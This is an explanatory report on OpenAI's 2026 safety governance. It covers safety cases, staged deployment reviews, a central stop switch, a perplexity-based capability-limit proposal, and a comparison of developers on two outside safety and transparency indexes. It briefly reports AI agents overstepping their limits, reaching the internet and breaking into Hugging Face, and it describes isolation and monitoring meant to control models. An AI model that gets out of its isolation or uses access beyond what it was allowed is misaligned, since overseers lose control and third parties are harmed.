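OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still writing a framework to codify the practice. The guidelines ask staff to anticipate how a run could go wrong and to record dissent. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the run, and someone must be able to pause it or return to an earlier version. After an incident, OpenAI would look for the root cause and publish what it found.

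Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, though still short of what a sufficiently advanced AI would require. He wanted the board and technical staff to have a veto too, so that the power did not rest with a single level of management. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards stopped it. Three days after the guidelines came news that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead this work.

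By 18 November, OpenAI was saying that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for ordinary work | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
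| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI relies on isolating models during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once deployed internally, a model can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its Slack messages, so the review before that deployment is especially important.

OpenAI also built a central system, the Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own program has no stop function. The main delay in September was between the alert and the decision, so a faster switch would not have fixed it. OpenAI says its monitoring now also halts a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

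OpenAI says these rules slow its releases, and they address much of the criticism made after the summer. But OpenAI itself decides whether a safety case is good enough. It says only that its safety advisers "may" review these judgements and that the Foundation's committee oversees them.

### Limits for every laboratory

OpenAI went further on 30 November, but mostly in what it asked of others. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Before the first, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor its model.

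To say when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they can monitor such models well enough.

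OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out this idea eight days earlier. He argued that AI might help produce major advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring could keep up. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. That is a serious gap, because a shelved model and a safer successor trained from the same base model could start with identical perplexity, and OpenAI's trouble in 2026 came largely from what models did with tools.

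OpenAI disclosed its own perplexity figures over several years, although they were commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot check the figures because they come from internal code.

The proposal could also help OpenAI commercially. OpenAI complained that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a shared limit would slow its competitors too. Perplexity mainly reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Altman had told TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining, so a limit there would restrain the companies ahead of it. The proposal appeared hours after Amodei published his own legislative ideas on the pace of development, so competition for political influence may also have affected its timing.

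OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a shared limit, under which developers might collectively cap the yearly growth of AI capability and an international agency would inspect them. The 2026 version proposes a yardstick but leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. OpenAI has therefore been fairly consistent in favouring restraint that also binds its competitors, but its brief decision to stop by itself in 2026 was new.

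OpenAI (2026) distinguishes its legal duties from "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Most of the year's new measures are internal practices.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who can enforce or change it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety committee's power to halt a release | Part of the 2025 restructuring terms | The attorneys general can enforce the terms |
| Publishing a framework for catastrophic risk and following it | California law | California can seek fines |
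| Safeguards while developing a Critical model | OpenAI's framework, to which California law gives some force | OpenAI can rewrite it |
| Training without live internet, and a safety review before each stage | OpenAI's current practice | OpenAI can change it |
| Safety cases | In use by OpenAI's account | OpenAI sets the standard |
| Capability limits | A proposal to all developers, with no number attached | Nobody yet |

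Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment, but did not name a level of perplexity at which OpenAI would stop if the others refused.

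## Outside ratings and comparison with other developers

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's sensitivity to safety criticism doesn't compare it with other developers. If its competitors became less careful or less open over the same years, the cause may be the market they share. Two groups have rated several developers more than once, which makes a rough comparison possible. The Future of Life Institute, which issued the 2023 pause letter, publishes the AI Safety Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT.

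### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators such as whether outsiders test models before release and whether employees can safely report concerns. The institute's staff collected evidence about each company from its own publications, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey they sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on this evidence, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted their letter grades into numbers (a C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

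| Edition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.32 (D+) | 2.13 (C) | 1.55 (D+) | 0.65 (F) |
| Summer 2025 | 2.10 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 1.76 (C-) | 1.06 (D) |
| Winter 2025 | 2.31 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.08 (C) | 1.10 (D) |
| Summer 2026 | 2.28 (C) | 2.66 (C+) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |

The apparent decline in OpenAI's latest grade comes from a drop of only 0.03 in its score, which took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grade as a C, but the institute printed a C in its table and a C+ in its discussion of the results. If five reviewers graded each of the six domains, one reviewer lowering one grade by a single step of 0.3 would reduce the overall score by 0.3/(5 × 6), or 0.01, so three such changes would account for the whole drop. The panel also had a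 new member, Robert Trager, so part of the change may reflect who was grading.

The criteria were nearly the same in the last two editions. The institute kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their models. Both additions are in the current harms domain, where OpenAI's grade still rose from C- to C. The first edition used a substantially different list, so OpenAI's large gain between 2024 and 2025 is harder to interpret. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. Answering can raise a company's score even if its practices stay the same.

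Governance is the domain most relevant to how a company treats its critics, because it covers whistleblowing as well as legal structure. OpenAI's governance grade fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a C. This was the only domain in which OpenAI's grade fell while the other three companies' grades held steady or rose. Reviewers gave OpenAI credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy but found that its record did not match the policy, citing its alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister. A one-step drop in a letter grade is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the accounts of former employees.

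The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, so it is not a neutral judge. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed, and another, Stuart Russell, signed the pause letter. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Any lasting bias against OpenAI would lower the company's scores in every edition, so it would not explain a change from one edition to the next.

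Reviewers received their evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, the training pauses and the dismissal of the three safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute still listed the July edition as its newest in early December, so the index does not cover the months when OpenAI's conduct changed most.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The university researchers rate companies more narrowly, on how much they disclose. They use 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two researchers separately score every indicator, and companies can contest the results. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reported that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions.

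| Edition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 48 | 36 | 40 | 54 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 49 | 51 | 47 | 60 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 46 | 41 | 31 | 41 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators but collected the evidence differently. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, which could include information the companies had not disclosed before. This accounts for much of the rise in the average score.

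In 2025 the researchers rewrote the test, keeping nine indicators unchanged, adapting 36 and writing 55 new ones. Many became harder to meet. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have. The totals therefore don't show how much of OpenAI's 14-point fall, if any, came from a real loss of openness rather than the harder test.

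OpenAI's rank among its competitors is easier to interpret, since they were all scored on the same indicators. Of the six companies that the researchers scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025, and Meta fell from first to last. Anthropic overtook OpenAI, and Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not: rewards for people who report flaws, and how long the company keeps users' data.

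### Why the two ratings diverge

Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's safety grade rose from D+ to C+ while its transparency score fell from 49 to 35. This is partly because the transparency test was rewritten, but mostly because the two ratings cover different things. The next table shows the share of available points OpenAI earned in each subject in 2025 for its model o3.

| Subject | OpenAI | Average of 13 companies |
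|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | 8% | 31% |
| Computing power | 0% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 37% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 43% |

OpenAI scored well above average on safety topics but disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. It was one of four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and one of three that published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. It lost most of its points on data, computing and design, where copyright lawsuits and competition give companies reasons to withhold information.

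The low total is therefore good evidence that OpenAI is secretive, and commercialization may well have made it more so, but the total is poor evidence that OpenAI ignored safety criticism. Researchers may need to know how OpenAI trained a model to check a safety claim, but most of the complaints about late system cards and rushed testing were not about training data.

### OpenAI against its competitors

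A simple way to look for a change peculiar to OpenAI is to subtract the average change of the other companies from its own:

difference = OpenAI's change − (Anthropic's change + Google's change + Meta's change) / 3

A negative result means that OpenAI did worse than its competitors over the period, even if its own score rose.

| Index and period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of the three | Difference | Criteria |
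|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Summer to Winter 2025 | +0.21 | +0.03 | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 | +0.08 | Mostly the same |
| Safety, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.07 | +0.22 | +0.05 | −0.08 | 35 kept, 2 added |
| Transparency, 2023 to 2024 | +1 | +15 | +7 | +6 | +9.3 | −8.3 | Same, but evidence collected differently |
| Transparency, 2024 to 2025 | −14 | −5 | −6 | −29 | −13.3 | −0.7 | Only 9 unchanged |

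Subtracting the other three companies' average change from OpenAI's removes the effect of anything that affected all four equally, such as stricter reviewers or harder questions. This leaves almost none of OpenAI's 14-point fall in transparency, because the other three fell by nearly as much on average.

But that average depends heavily on Meta, which lost 29 points. Without Meta, the difference for 2024 to 2025 is −8.5. Excluding Meta also changes the result for the latest safety scores from −0.08 to +0.01. With only three comparison companies, one company's good or bad year can decide the result. The calculation also doesn't correct for changes in criteria that affected the companies unequally. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote their own transparency reports, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's.

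Both safety differences are too small to mean much, and they cancel out. OpenAI did worse on transparency than Anthropic and Google in both periods, with or without Meta in the comparison. The ratings therefore support a relative decline in OpenAI's general openness, but they do not show a relative decline in its safety practices between the summer of 2025 and June 2026.

The most serious problem with subtracting the other developers' scores from OpenAI's is that Anthropic, Google and Meta were also selling AI and competing for customers, so they do not show what OpenAI would have been like without commercial pressure. If that pressure had lowered each of the four companies' scores by ten points, the subtraction would cancel out the effect. The ratings also start in late 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old. There is no score for OpenAI from when it published GPT-2, so the ratings cannot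 be used to test whether it was more careful before it had a business.

Neither index measures how a company responds to criticism. The reviewers come closest when they grade whistleblowing or the handling of incidents, but a company can earn high marks for tests and documents that it would have produced even without criticism. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker with the same limitation, since it rates how models behave as autonomous agents.

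### Google's late safety report

Individual decisions can sometimes be compared more directly than scores. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI had let paying customers use deep research for 23 days before it published a system card. Both companies presented the first release as an early stage. Wan and colleagues' list of companies that published risk evaluations on release included OpenAI, for o3, but not Google.

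That April, Fortune's Nolan and Kahn reported critics' complaints that Google had broken public promises. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the same month. The two companies drew similar complaints within weeks, which competition between them explains better than a change of attitude inside OpenAI does, though it makes neither delay more defensible. OpenAI's refusal to publish a report for GPT-4.1 was a separate decision that Google's delay does not help explain.

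### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic, which many of OpenAI's critics hold up as the more careful company, has weakened its own main safety policy, which makes the comparison harder for them. The Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit Anthropic to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment in February 2026, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

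OpenAI had added its own exception for competitors ten months earlier, when it revised the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic arguably gave up more, because it withdrew a promise to stop, while OpenAI's framework still called for a halt at the Critical level. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

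All four companies weakened the commitment that safety critics may have valued most. Critics who cite OpenAI's exception as proof that it in particular stopped listening have to explain why its competitors did much the same. OpenAI still retreated, but a retreat by all four is what one would expect if commercial competition makes promises to stop too hard to keep. OpenAI may have made the change easier for the others by going first, though there is no good evidence of that.

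Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition, despite the reviewers' complaint. The reviewers liked its detailed thresholds and its provisions for outside review. The grades are a poor guide to whether a company keeps its promises, since a better-written policy can make up for a withdrawn one.

### Whether low scores change what companies do

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said of the first edition of its ratings that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By 2026, the institute was describing its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A bad grade does not always create that pressure. When the French developer Mistral came last in July 2026, it replied that the institute's framework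 did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

There is more evidence that the transparency researchers influenced what companies disclose. In 2024, 14 companies wrote reports for them and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some set up internal procedures to do this. In 2025 some companies described for the first time how they protect their models from theft, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the index. The companies disclosed more about their practices, but there is no evidence that they changed them. Some disclosures also did not last. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, when only seven companies submitted reports. OpenAI took part in both years but gained only one point in 2024, when most companies gained far more.

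There is no documented case of OpenAI changing a safety practice because of a low score. The closest case concerns its employees' use of models before public release. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and it was the only company to disclose how outside testing and internal use were related. In July 2026 the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use began. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model passed from research to its employees. That is close to what the institute had recommended, but OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave the company a much stronger reason to act.
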